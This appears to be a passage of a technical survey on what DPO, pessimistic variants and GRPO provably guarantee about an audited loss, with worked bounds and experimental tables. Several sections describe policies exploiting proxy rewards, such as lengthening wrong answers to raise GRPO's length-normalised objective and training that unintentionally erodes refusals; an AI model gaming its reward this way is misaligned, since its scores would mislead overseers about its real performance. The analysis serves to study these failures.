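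Developers can check this assumption, and it fails. If the model could learn to give one particular response every time, $C$ is at least 1 divided by the reference model's probability of that response. For a response with a log-probability of −40 under the reference model, $C$ is at least about $2\times10^{17}$.

Song and colleagues also prove that DPO needs global coverage. Their construction has three responses, of which the reference policy can generate only the first two. The implicit rewards of those two are too low by the same amount $s$, so the margin between them is correct. But their probabilities are multiplied by $e^{-s/\beta}$, and the third response receives the rest. With $\beta=0.1$, an error of $s=0.1$ moves 63% of the probability to a response outside the data. Song and colleagues conclude that the policy's objective is minus infinity, but the infinity comes from the KL penalty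 on a response with zero reference probability. The audited loss would be at most 0.63 higher than the optimal policy's.

A weaker condition is enough for RLHF with a separate reward model. If the learned rewards lie between $-R'$ and $R'$, the resulting policy's KL divergence from the reference policy is at most $2R'/\beta$, so only policies within that distance need coverage. A developer can enforce the reward bound by clipping. The coverage constant remains the obstacle, because with $R'=1$ and $\beta=0.1$ the policy's density ratio can be as large as $e^{20}$, or about 500 million.

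Their practical proposal, hybrid preference optimization (HyPO), adds a KL penalty to the DPO loss and estimates it on responses sampled from the current policy. These samples need no labels. On the summarisation task, HyPO lowered the smaller model's KL divergence from 44.9 to 27.1 and raised its win rate from 42.2% to 46.4%. For the larger model, the divergence fell from 69.0 to 49.0 and the win rate rose from 44.4% to 50.5%. The divergences are still far above 2, beyond which Pinsker's inequality gives no guarantee, so the lemmas can't explain the improvement.

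In the opening example, a small HyPO penalty would leave A and C with about half the probability each, because the reference policy gives them equal probability. This prevents the extreme outcome, but the audited loss would still be about 0.5. An unlabelled sample is enough to detect that the policy has started to grant refunds, but not that refunds are wrong.

### Pessimistic objectives

Another approach is to penalise responses more heavily when the data leave their rewards uncertain, which researchers call pessimism. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, do this by changing one line of DPO. With $z$ for the ratio $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$, their chi-squared preference optimization (χPO) replaces the implicit reward $\beta\log z$ with

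$$\beta\,(z+\log z)$$

The extra term corresponds to a chi-squared penalty on top of the KL penalty. For rewards between 0 and 1 and $\beta=0.1$, the best policy under a KL penalty alone can make a response up to $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times as probable as before. Under the mixed penalty, the limit is about 11 times, up to a constant factor.

The advantage appears in a four-response example from Huang and colleagues. In a version with 100 pairs, the reference policy gives a mediocre response 50% of the time, a bad one 49% of the time, and each of two rare ones 0.5% of the time. The mediocre response has a reward of 0.5, one rare response has a reward of 1, and the other has a reward of 0. The reward model starts with the information that one of the rare responses is good, but not which one. There is a 13% chance that neither appears in the 100 pairs, in which case the reward model may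 pick the wrong one. The table shows the effects of that mistake at $\beta=0.1$.

| | Reference policy | DPO | χPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the mediocre response | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.93 |
| Probability of the wrongly favoured response | 0.005 | 0.60 | 0.03 |
| Expected true reward | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.47 |

With 100 pairs, tuning $\beta$ up to 0.22 would bring DPO's expected reward to about 0.42, closing most of the gap. Huang and colleagues prove that with more data the gap in convergence becomes exponential, even when each method uses its best $\beta$.

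Their general theorem says that with $n$ pairs, for any comparison policy $\pi^*$, the shortfall in expected reward is at most of order

$$V e^{2R}\sqrt{\frac{C^{\pi^*}\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}$$

Here $R$ is the largest true reward, $V$ bounds the differences between implicit rewards, $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies in the class, and $\delta$ is the failure probability. The coverage term $C^{\pi^*}$ is 1 plus the chi-squared divergence of $\pi^*$ from the reference policy. It requires coverage only of the policy we hope to match, whereas DPO's guarantee requires coverage of every policy that training might return.

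A developer can measure and clip $V$, but the other conditions are harder to check. Choices must follow the Bradley–Terry model, the policy class must contain the optimal policy for the mixed penalty, and the best $\beta$ depends on unknown rewards. A value of $\beta$ that doesn't depend on them gives a weaker bound, with $C^{\pi^*}$ outside the square root. Huang and colleagues prove that no algorithm can achieve this kind of guarantee without the Bradley–Terry assumption. The guarantee also requires a very large dataset. For a class with a billion 16-bit parameters, $\log|\Pi|$ is about 11 billion. With $R=1$, $V=2$ and $C^{\pi^*}=10$, guaranteeing a shortfall below 0.1 would take about $2\times10^{15}$ pairs.

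Huang and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter Pythia model on the summarisation task and used GPT-4o as the judge. χPO made the most difference when training was too long or the penalty was too weak.

| $\beta$ | Passes over the data | DPO win rate | χPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 55.8% | 56.5% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 38.0% | 48.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 14.7% | 50.6% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 0.5% | 51.6% |

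The first row is a standard setup for DPO, and there the difference is within the noise.

Several pessimistic methods followed. *LatentCP-DPO* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) mentions one by Kim and colleagues (2025), which guards against the worst preference distribution within a chi-squared neighbourhood, and one by Barla and colleagues (2026), which uses an ensemble of policies. Liu, Xu and colleagues' own method trains a pilot policy with DPO, then uses separate labelled pairs to work out which preferences the pilot can predict reliably. It trains the final policy against the least favourable rewards that fit those predictions. If neither order of a pair can be ruled out, the objective pushes the margin towards zero. If one order can be ruled out, the objective pushes it towards a moderate value, such as 1.10 when the settings allow a 25% chance of the opposite preference.

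Liu and colleagues' guarantee again contains a coverage coefficient, which compares reward errors on the policy's responses with errors on the labelled pairs and can't be calculated without the true reward. The guarantee also assumes bounded scores and a correct preference model. Liu and colleagues prove that pessimism can leave a bias that more unlabelled data don't remove. On Nectar, a dataset of ranked responses, Qwen3-8B ordered 66.6% of pairs correctly with their method and 66.5% with DPO. The measurable gain was that their method's sets of plausible rankings were 2.8% smaller on average at the same target reliability.

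### A bound from correlation

A developer who has audited some of the reference policy's responses can use a different guarantee. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, assume that the training reward, or proxy, has a correlation of $r>0$ with the true reward over the responses of a base policy. If gains over the base policy are measured in standard deviations, then

$$\text{true gain}\ge\frac1r\Big(\text{proxy gain}-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\Big)$$

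where $\chi^2$ is the divergence of the new policy from the base policy. To see why, scale both rewards to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The proxy equals $r$ times the true reward plus $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ times a remainder that is uncorrelated with the true reward. By the chi-squared lemma, the average of that remainder can rise by at most $\sqrt{\chi^2}$.

Suppose the base policy grants a forbidden refund in 20% of its responses, so the audited loss has a standard deviation of 0.4. With a correlation of 0.8, a divergence of 1 and a proxy gain of 0.9, the true gain is at least (0.9 − 0.6)/0.8, or 0.375 standard deviations. The audited loss therefore falls by at least 0.375 × 0.4 = 0.15, from 0.20 to 0.05 or less. With a proxy gain of 0.5, the bound is negative and does not guarantee any improvement.

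This bound gives an absolute level because the audit of the base policy supplies one. The developer can estimate the correlation from that audit and the proxy gain from the new policy's scores. The divergence is harder to estimate because a few responses with enormous ratios can dominate it. For HyPO's divergence of 27.1 on the summarisation task, $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ is at least 750,000. At a correlation of 0.8, the proxy gain would then have to exceed 450,000 standard deviations.

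Laidlaw and colleagues tested the idea with a large reward model as the true reward and a smaller one as the proxy. The base policy had a true reward of 16.37. Training without a penalty lowered it to 9.16, while the best KL penalty raised it to 16.81 and the best chi-squared penalty raised it to 16.94. The drop without a penalty is much clearer than the difference between the two penalties, which is smaller than the variation between the KL runs.

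For an agent that acts in several steps, the relevant divergence is between the situations it reaches and those the base policy reaches. In a simulation of insulin dosing, a policy whose individual doses stayed close to the base policy's still drove patients' glucose levels far outside the healthy range. A customer-service agent could change each reply only a little and still end up in conversations that the base policy would rarely reach.

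### Likelihood displacement

Something similar to the opening example happens in real training runs. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) define likelihood displacement as training that lowers both the loss and the average log-probability of the preferred responses. They call it benign if the responses that gain probability are as good as the preferred ones, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

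They first studied it in a simple setting. Each prompt contained a statement, and the model had to generate a single token indicating agreement or disagreement. They trained the model with DPO on one prompt at a time. The table shows the largest fall in the preferred token's probability during training, averaged over ten prompts.

| Model | Preferred and rejected token | Probability of the preferred token | Other tokens that gained |
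|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Yes, No | 0.99 to 0.03 | Other spellings of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure, Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | "Maybe", "No", "Never" |
| OLMo-1B | No, Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No, Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | "yes", "Yeah" |

The first row is harmless if an audit accepts any spelling. In the other rows, training on two tokens with similar meanings also raised the probability of tokens with the opposite meaning.

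A model scores each token by taking the dot product of the token's vector with the model's internal representation of the text so far. DPO moves the representation in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's. Suppose the preferred token is "No", with vector (−1, 0.2), and the rejected token is "Never", with vector (−1.2, 0). A third token, "Yes", has vector (1, 0). Subtracting the vector for "Never" from the vector for "No" gives (0.2, 0.2). Adding this to the representation changes the score of "No" by −0.16, that of "Never" by −0.24 and that of "Yes" by +0.20. The score of "No" rises relative to that of "Never", which lowers the DPO loss, but the score of "Yes" rises relative to both. In a real model the token vectors change too, which can offset part of this effect.

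Razin and colleagues then trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to prefer refusals on unsafe prompts. The model's refusal rate on SORRY-Bench, a set of unsafe requests, fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. If an audit counts every failure to refuse as a fault, the audited loss rose from 0.256 to 0.666, even though the training was meant to lower it.

The centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score measures similarity between longer responses. It adds up the model's internal representations over the tokens of each response, takes the dot product of the two sums, and subtracts the squared length of the preferred response's sum. Pairs with high scores are likely to cause displacement. Removing them prevented the loss of refusals more effectively than adding a term to the training loss that directly rewards the preferred response. Unlike the coverage constants, this score can be computed before training, but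 it does not bound the audited loss.

Later work by Gopalan and colleagues supports attempts to limit displacement, though less directly. In their experiments on exam questions, DPOP, the DPO variant that discourages displacement, was more accurate than DPO.

A policy can improve while the responses in its training data become less probable, because the data may contain only mediocre responses. Song and colleagues give an example in which the reward is a linear function of two features. As printed, the highest reward goes to a response already in the data, but the example works if the two weights are swapped. The recorded responses then have rewards of 1 and 5.5, and an unseen response has a reward of 10. A linear model can learn the weights from the recorded pair, and with $\beta=1$ the policy generates the unseen response 99% of the time. Both recorded responses become less probable as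 the policy improves.

In a simulation where responses shared no features, so learning about one gave no information about the others, DPO also raised the average probability of unseen responses, regardless of their quality. The result of displacement therefore depends on how the network generalises, which the DPO loss on recorded pairs doesn't measure.

### Fresh pairs from the current policy

On-policy DPO replaces the fixed dataset with pairs sampled from the current policy and labelled during training. At the time of sampling, the data and the policy have the same distribution, so the density ratio is 1 and there is no change of distribution to correct for. Any faulty behaviour that the samples miss must be rare in the policy's own output. For example, if 1,000 fresh pairs (2,000 responses) contain no forbidden refund, we can be 95% confident that the policy grants one in at most about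 0.15% of responses to such prompts.

This protection weakens as soon as the policy changes. By Pinsker's inequality, an update with a KL divergence of 0.02 could add up to 10 percentage points to the audited loss, so the developer must keep sampling the model's responses.

When fresh pairs are collected also matters. If the refund agent gives response C with probability $s$ and response A otherwise, a fresh pair compares the two with probability $2s(1-s)$. At $s=0.05$, that is nearly one pair in ten, and training on the labels quickly makes C less likely. Once the policy has reached the state in the opening table, only one pair in five billion contains both responses, and the rest compare C with itself. Mixing in responses from the reference policy would restore the comparisons between A and C.

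The source of the labels also matters. If a reward model trained on old pairs labels the new ones, its mistakes on unfamiliar responses remain, and sampling may lead the policy to them. Fresh labels from people or a reliable checker can correct these mistakes. But comparisons still leave the absolute loss unknown, and they can't teach a policy to give a good response it never samples.

Experiments generally favour freshly sampled data. Song and colleagues cite Tang and colleagues (2024), who repeatedly found that online methods outperformed offline ones and concluded that sampling from the current policy was essential. There are exceptions, such as Shi and colleagues' example with a limited policy class. Like on-policy DPO, GRPO avoids the change of distribution by sampling from its own policy.

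## What GRPO guarantees about the success rate

A guarantee for GRPO doesn't require the coverage constants that make DPO's bounds weak. Suppose the reward is exactly one minus the audited loss and is always 0 or 1, which rules out false passes. The audited loss on each prompt is then $1-p$, where $p$ is the success rate.

### The function that the updates climb

REINFORCE, a method from 1992, is the simplest relative of GRPO. It samples a response $y$ and moves the parameters in the direction $r(y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y)$, where $\nabla$ is the gradient with respect to the parameters. Since $\nabla\log\pi=\nabla\pi/\pi$, the average of this direction over sampled responses is

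$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)\,\frac{\nabla\pi(y)}{\pi(y)}=\nabla\sum_y r(y)\,\pi(y)=\nabla p$$

REINFORCE therefore climbs the success rate itself, on average.

GRPO first subtracts the mean reward. This doesn't change the average direction, because the probabilities always sum to 1 and $\nabla\log\pi$ therefore averages to zero. GRPO then divides by the standard deviation, which is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ for rewards of 0 and 1. In a large group, the average update is

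$$\frac{\nabla p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}=\nabla\big(2\arcsin\sqrt p\,\big)$$

This is how Davis and Recht derive GRPO's effective objective, the arcsine of the square root of the success rate. The derivation assumes a single update per batch, no KL penalty and no division by response length.

The factor $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ is the weight that a prompt receives. It is 2 at a success rate of 50% and about 10 at 1% or 99%. In a small group the weight is less extreme. If $k$ of the other $G-1$ responses are right, let $b_k$ be the advantage of a right response and $a_k$ that of a wrong one. Davis and Recht show that the exact weight is the average of $b_k-a_k$:

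$$w_G(p)=\sum_{k=0}^{G-1}\binom{G-1}{k}p^k(1-p)^{G-1-k}\,(b_k-a_k)$$

In a group of two responses, the advantages are 1 and −1 if the rewards differ and zero otherwise. The weight is then 1 at every success rate, so GRPO does gradient ascent on the same function as REINFORCE. The formula gives the following values for other group sizes.

| Group size | Weight at a success rate of 1% | Weight at a success rate of 50% | Ratio |
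|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 1.73 | 1.62 | 1.07 |
| 64 | 6.7 | 2.0 | 3.4 |
| Unlimited | 10.1 | 2.0 | 5.0 |

The small constant that implementations add to the standard deviation also makes the weights more even. With one right answer in 64, the standard deviation is 0.124, so a constant of 0.0001 has almost no effect. A constant of 0.1 would reduce the weight at very low success rates from 7.9 to 4.4, and the weight at 50% from 2.0 to 1.7. With a very large constant, GRPO divides every group by nearly the same number and again optimizes the plain success rate.

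Dividing by the variance instead of the standard deviation makes the function approximately the log-odds, $\log(p/(1-p))$. Training only on the correct responses, with equal weight, makes it approximately $\log p$. All of these functions increase with $p$, so they give the same ranking of policies on a single prompt.

### A bound on the failure rate

GRPO's function supports a domination lemma. Scale it to run from 0 to 1:

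$$s=\frac{2}{\pi}\arcsin\sqrt p$$

Then, on every prompt,

$$1-p\le 1.14\,(1-s)$$

Davis and Recht don't state this inequality, but it follows from their result. Let $\varphi$ be the angle whose cosine is $\sqrt p$. Then the failure rate $1-p$ is $\sin^2\varphi$, and $1-s$ is $2\varphi/\pi$. Dividing the first by the second gives $\frac{\pi}{2}\sin^2\varphi/\varphi$. This ratio peaks at 1.138, where $\tan\varphi=2\varphi$, which corresponds to $\varphi=1.166$ and a success rate of 15.5%.

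The inequality still holds when averaged over prompts, so if the average of $s$ is 0.9, the audited loss is at most 11.4%. No smaller constant would work, because if 13.5% of prompts have a success rate of 15.5% and the rest have a success rate of 100%, the average of $s$ is 0.9 and the audited loss is 11.4%.

This constant is better than DPO's 1/log 2, or 1.44, and the lemma bounds the audited loss rather than the pair error. As with DPO's lemmas, counting errors directly gives a better estimate, but the lemma shows that if $s$ goes to 1 on every prompt, the audited loss goes to zero.

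### Two prompts on which the objective misleads

If improving a policy on one prompt makes it worse on another, the policy may never get that far, and a higher average of $s$ can then come with a lower average success rate. The following example, which is also not in Davis and Recht's paper, has two equally common prompts.

| | Success rate, prompt 1 | Success rate, prompt 2 | Average success rate | Average $s$ |
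|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.01 | 0.49 | 25% | 0.279 |
| After | 0.20 | 0.20 | 20% | 0.295 |

The values of $s$ on the two prompts are 0.064 and 0.494 before the change and 0.295 on both after it. The new policy scores better on GRPO's effective objective, although its audited loss is 80% instead of 75%. The domination bound still holds, but it falls from 82% to 80% while the loss rises.

This happens because the objective gives extra weight to prompts that the model rarely answers correctly. At the starting point, a gain of one percentage point on prompt 1 offsets a loss of up to five points on prompt 2. Small groups avoid most of this distortion. With groups of 64, the objective is still higher for the second policy, but with groups of four, moving to that policy lowers it from 0.250 to 0.204 on the same scale from 0 to 1.

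The conflict arises only if the policy can't improve its success rate on both prompts. As Davis and Recht point out, a sufficiently expressive model maximizes any of these functions by putting all its probability on correct answers. A real model has limited capacity and training time, so the weights can affect which policy training produces.

Dropping the division by the standard deviation removes the distortion. Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization*, name Dr. GRPO and GPG as variants that do this. On average, the updates in these variants follow the gradient of the success rate averaged over prompts, so the change in the table would lower their objective. However, they put less weight on hard prompts than GRPO does. Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any other function to the plain success rate, but they expect the best choice to vary between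 tasks and find its practical effect hard to predict.

### Clipping as a lower bound

The results so far describe the average direction of an update. A different result, about the value of GRPO's clipped objective, can prove that a finite step has improved the policy.

Let the old policy have success rate $p$ and the new one $p'$. Take $\rho_i$ as the new policy's probability of the whole response $i$ divided by the old policy's, and let the advantage $A_i$ be the reward minus the group mean, without division by the standard deviation. For groups sampled from the old policy,

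$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min\big(\rho_iA_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_i,1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)A_i\big)\Big]\le\Big(1-\frac1G\Big)(p'-p)$$

The proof is short:

1. The minimum of two numbers is at most the first of them, so the left side is at most the average of $\rho_iA_i$.
2. Weighting old responses by $\rho_i$ turns an average under the old policy into an average under the new one. The average of $\rho_ir_i$ is therefore $p'$.
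3. The other responses in the group are independent of response $i$, and $\rho_i$ averages to 1. The average of $\rho_ir_j$ is therefore $p$ for each of them.
4. The advantage is $(1-1/G)\,r_i$ minus $1/G$ times the sum of the other rewards. Combining the terms gives $(1-1/G)(p'-p)$.

The factor $1-1/G$ appears because the group mean includes each response's own reward. *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning* (Gong, Ye and colleagues, 2026) notes that this shrinks the expected gradient by the same factor.

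Suppose the old policy is right 25% of the time. The new policy multiplies the probability of every right response by 1.4 and of every wrong response by 0.867, so the success rate rises to 35%. With $\varepsilon=0.2$ and groups of four, clipping reduces the ratio of 1.4 to 1.2, and the expected objective is 0.047. Dividing this by 0.75 gives a lower bound of 6.25 percentage points on the gain in success rate, while the true gain is 10 points.

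The inequality holds however far the policy moves, and it doesn't require rewards of 0 and 1. Subtracting a KL penalty keeps it valid because the penalty is never negative. But the guarantee is conservative. With $\varepsilon=0.2$ and right-or-wrong rewards, the guaranteed improvement in success rate is at most 10 percentage points on a prompt.

### How standard GRPO loses the certificate

*Revisiting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards from a Contrastive Perspective* (2026) gives the standard objective, which, unlike the version in the proof, uses per-token ratios and divides by the standard deviation and by response length.

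Per-token ratios don't account for how tokens interact. Suppose a response has two tokens, each of which is "not" with probability 0.47, and the response is right if exactly one of them is "not". The success rate is 2 × 0.47 × 0.53, or 49.8%. The new policy raises both probabilities to 0.55. Raising only one would increase the success rate by 0.48 percentage points. The per-token objective averages the effects of the two separate changes, so in large groups it is 0.0048. But raising both makes double negatives more common, and the success rate falls to 49.5%. All the token ratios lie between 0.85 and 1.17, so clipping has no effect.

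Developers accept the bias from per-token ratios because, as Zhou and colleagues explain, the product of the ratios would correct the gradient exactly but has a variance that grows exponentially with the length of the response. They prove that the squared bias shrinks with the square of the learning rate. With a single update per batch, every ratio is 1 and the bias disappears.

On a single prompt with right-or-wrong rewards, the expected clipped objective after dividing by the standard deviation is at most $w_G(p)\,(p'-p)$, so a positive value still implies a higher success rate. Across prompts, however, the objective can be positive while the average success rate falls, even when steps are too small to trigger clipping. With groups of 64, raising one prompt's success rate from 1% to 1.2% adds 0.0135 to the total, and lowering another's from 49% to 48.4% subtracts 0.0119. The total is positive,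 but the average success rate falls from 25% to 24.8%.

Dividing by length can make the objective positive before the policy has changed. If wrong answers are longer than right ones, their negative advantages get less weight, so the advantages no longer cancel on average. The policy can then raise the objective by making its wrong answers longer, without answering more questions correctly.

A more basic difficulty is that the inequality concerns an average over all responses, but GRPO optimises the objective on a finite sample. A large model can make the sampled right answers more probable and the sampled wrong answers less probable while getting worse on responses outside the sample. Evaluating the objective on fresh responses from the old policy avoids this overfitting but can miss rare failures. If the old policy gives a particular wrong response one time in a million and the new policy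 gives it half the time, its probability ratio is 500,000. A sample of 10,000 responses from the old policy has about a 1% chance of containing that response, and if the sample misses it, the objective can look positive. Sampling from the new policy would reveal the failure almost immediately.

### Older bounds on policy improvement

The clipped objective comes from earlier work on agents that take many actions in sequence. Changing such an agent's policy also changes the situations it meets later, and comparing policies only on the situations the old policy met doesn't account for this.

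Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, handle this by changing the policy only slightly. Their update follows a new policy $\pi'$ with probability $\alpha$ and the old policy otherwise. Let $\mathbb{A}$ be the average advantage of the new policy's actions in the situations that the old policy reaches. The gain in performance is at least

$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\gamma}\left(\mathbb{A}-\frac{2\alpha\gamma\epsilon}{1-\gamma(1-\alpha)}\right)$$

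where $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count, and $\epsilon$ is the largest average advantage, positive or negative, that the new policy has in any situation. For small $\alpha$, the penalty is proportional to $\alpha^2$ and the gain to $\alpha$, so a small enough step always helps if $\mathbb{A}$ is positive. With rewards up to 1, $\mathbb{A}=0.1$ and $\gamma=0.99$, Kakade and Langford's recommended step is $\alpha=0.00025$, and the guaranteed gain is 0.00125.

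Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, extend the result from mixtures to any new policy. Their penalty is

$$\frac{4\epsilon\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\alpha^2$$

where $\alpha$ is now the largest total variation between the old and new policies in any situation, and $\epsilon$ is the largest advantage of any action. The estimated gain minus this penalty is zero for the current policy and never exceeds the true gain of another. Maximising it at each step therefore can't make the policy worse.

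If each token counts as an action, the penalty's coefficient is 39,600 with $\gamma=0.99$ and advantages of up to 1. Keeping the penalty below 0.01 would then limit the total variation to 0.0005 at every token. GRPO gives all tokens of a response the same advantage, which corresponds to $\gamma=1$ and makes the coefficient infinite. But if a whole response counts as one action, there are no later situations for the policy to change. We can then set $\gamma=0$, which removes both penalties, so the whole-response inequality has none.

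Schulman and colleagues acknowledge that the coefficient from their theory would make steps very small, so their practical method limits the average KL divergence instead. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) later proved that a step within such a limit can reduce performance only by a bounded amount, which is weaker than guaranteeing improvement. PPO, from which GRPO takes its clipping, departs further from the theory. It clips the ratio and drops the penalty, as *ExO-PPO* (2026) describes. *Learning Perturbation Robust Policies for LLM Agents with Stable Optimization* (2026) restates the bound for agents built on language models, again on the condition that training keeps the change in the policy under control.

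Mroueh, Dupuis and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Group Relative Policy Optimization*, derive a bound of this type for GRPO itself. For rewards between 0 and 1 with standard deviation $\sigma$ under the old policy $\pi$, the new policy $\pi'$ satisfies

$$p'-p\ \ge\ \mathcal{L}-\frac{2(1-\sigma)}{\sigma}\,\mathrm{TV}(\pi',\pi)$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the expected objective without clipping, using whole-response ratios. The coefficient of the penalty grows without limit as the success rate approaches 0 or 1. Mroueh and colleagues take this as a reason to leave out groups in which all the rewards are equal.

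The inequality is true, but it can't certify an improvement. The paper's proof shows that $\mathcal{L}$ equals $(p'-p)/\sigma$. The total variation is at least $p'-p$, and the standard deviation of a reward between 0 and 1 is at most 1/2. Substituting these facts makes the right-hand side at most zero, apart from a negligible effect of the stabilising constant. For example, if the success rate rises from 50% to 60% with a total variation of 0.1, the bound is 0.2 − 0.2 = 0. The factor of 2 isn't necessary, and without it the bound in this example would be 0.1, the true gain. On a single prompt, the exact relation $p'-p=\sigma\mathcal{L}$ is simpler and stronger than either version.

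Mroueh and colleagues tested the advice to leave out groups with equal rewards by training Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small open model, on GSM8K with groups of 16. Standard GRPO was unstable and reached at most 45% accuracy. Leaving out the groups with equal rewards made training stable and raised accuracy to 50%. The advantages in these groups are zero, so leaving them out only removes the KL penalty on their prompts. The gain probably comes from removing that penalty rather than from anything in the bound.

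### A success rate above the starting point

Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, derives a guarantee over many rounds of training by assuming that GRPO fully solves its optimisation problem in each round. The analysis leaves out clipping and assumes the policy can be any distribution. Each round uses advantages from the previous policy and a KL penalty of strength $\beta$ for moving away from a fixed reference policy.

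The best policy in each round is then the reference policy with its right answers made more probable and its wrong answers less probable, as in the derivation of DPO. The odds of success follow a simple rule:

$$\frac{p_n}{1-p_n}=\frac{p_{\text{ref}}}{1-p_{\text{ref}}}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{1}{\beta\sqrt{p_{n-1}(1-p_{n-1})+\varepsilon_0}}\right)$$

Here $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference policy's success rate and $\varepsilon_0$ is the stabilising constant. The exponential is greater than 1, so if $p_{\text{ref}}$ is neither 0 nor 1, the success rate after every round exceeds $p_{\text{ref}}$ for any $\beta$. Mroueh states this for fixed points, which are success rates that a further round leaves unchanged.

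The guarantee is relative to the starting success rate, not the previous round's, so the rate can fall from one round to the next. With $p_{\text{ref}}=0.2$ and $\beta=1$, it rises to 75% in the first round and then falls towards a fixed point at 68%. The success rate may also fail to converge, as Mroueh found for $p_{\text{ref}}=0.001$ and $\beta=5$, where it goes from 0.1% to 35% and then back down to 0.15%. A sufficiently large $\beta$ guarantees convergence if training starts close enough to a fixed point. If the reference policy never succeeds, the success rate stays at zero.

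Real training only approximates the best policy in each round. Mroueh proves that if the resulting errors, measured in total variation, add up to at most $\delta$ over all rounds, the success rate ends within $2\delta$ of the fixed point. This guarantees an improvement only if the fixed point exceeds the starting rate by more than $2\delta$.

In Mroueh's experiment, again with Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on GSM8K, the average success rate on 1,319 test questions rose from 21% to 37.5% after one pass over the training data. Questions that the model had never answered correctly hardly changed, as the theory predicts. But the experiment used $\beta=0.1$, for which the rule multiplies the odds of success by at least $e^{20}$, or about 500 million. The model should then fail a question with an initial success rate of 2% only about once in ten million attempts. The trained model's success rate was far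 lower, so the assumption that GRPO fully solves each round is far from true. The theory also doesn't cover questions outside the training data, such as these test questions.

### Sampling error and the distance from the best policy

Zhou and colleagues analyse gradual training with noisy updates instead. They begin with a version of GRPO that has no division by the standard deviation or length, no ratios and no KL penalty. Its gradient estimate for one prompt is an average over all pairs of responses in the group, of

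$$\tfrac12\big(\nabla\log\pi(y_i)-\nabla\log\pi(y_j)\big)(r_i-r_j)$$

Statisticians call an average of this kind a U-statistic and have studied its errors since the 1940s. A pair of answers with equal rewards contributes nothing, while a pair with one right and one wrong answer raises the probability of the right one and lowers that of the wrong one.

The estimate is correct on average. Gong and colleagues, whose group overlaps with Zhou's, give its mean squared error exactly for $B$ prompts with $G$ responses each:

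$$\frac{c_1}{B}+\frac{c_2}{BG}+\frac{c_3}{BG(G-1)}$$

The first term comes from the choice of prompts and the second from the choice of responses. The third comes from using the group's average in place of the true success rate, and it shrinks quickly as groups grow. For a fixed total number of responses, the best group size is $1+\sqrt{c_3/c_1}$.

Zhou and colleagues checked the size of the third term with 500 arithmetic questions and small Qwen models. With groups of eight, the error of GRPO's estimates was close to that of an ideal method that knows the true success rate, and with groups of 32 or 64 the two errors were almost identical. GRPO's error was also much lower than REINFORCE's at every group size.

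The next step turns gradient error into a bound on the suboptimality gap, the difference between the policy's average success rate and the best that any setting of its parameters can achieve. If the gap starts at $\Delta_0$, the gradient's mean squared error is at most $M$ and the learning rate is a constant $\eta$, the expected gap after $n$ updates is at most

$$(1-2\mu\eta+L\mu\eta^2)^n\,\Delta_0+\frac{L\,\eta\,M}{2\mu\,(2-L\eta)}$$

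The first term shrinks with training, but the second remains because noisy updates keep moving the policy. If the learning rate falls in proportion to $1/n$, the whole bound also shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, provided the initial learning rate is high enough.

Here $L$ limits how quickly the gradient can change, and $\mu$ comes from a much stronger assumption, the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition. It requires the squared length of the gradient to be at least $2\mu$ times the gap everywhere. This rules out plateaus where the policy is poor but the gradient is almost zero, which policies do have. For example, if a policy has one parameter $\theta$ and a success rate of $\sigma(\theta)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, then at a success rate of 0.1% its squared gradient is about 0.000001 and its gap is 0.999, so $\mu$ can be at most 0.0000005. If a policy never succeeds but could do better,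 its gradient is zero and its gap is positive, so no positive $\mu$ satisfies the condition.

Zhou and colleagues extend part of the analysis to GRPO with normalisation, per-token ratios and a KL penalty. They prove that if rewards are right-or-wrong and success rates stay away from 0 and 1, the parameters approach a maximum of the arcsine objective minus the penalty. They hold the group size fixed, but Davis and Recht's exact formula gives the arcsine only for large groups, so the result can hold only approximately for small ones. Zhou and colleagues leave out length weighting and the more elaborate optimisers that developers now use.

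Their experiments on group size are less conclusive. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on GSM8K with 1,024 responses per update and repeated each setting five times. Groups of 32 did best at every checkpoint except one, but most of the differences were not statistically significant. Zhou and colleagues argue that the best size doesn't depend on how long training has run. Gong and colleagues found that it can change during training, so they re-estimate it every 50 updates. Their adaptive method outperformed fixed group sizes on mathematics and coding tasks with a modest increase in training time.

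### One attempt or many

Even a guarantee that the average success rate rises applies only to audits that judge one response at a time. With a proof checker, a developer can sample hundreds of attempts and keep any that passes, so the model fails on a theorem only if every attempt fails. If each attempt at a theorem succeeds independently with probability $p$, at least one of $N$ attempts succeeds with probability $1-(1-p)^N$. If $p$ falls from 1% to 0.1%, the chance of success on a single attempt drops by less than one percentage point, but the chance of finding a proof in 512 attempts drops from 99% to 40%.

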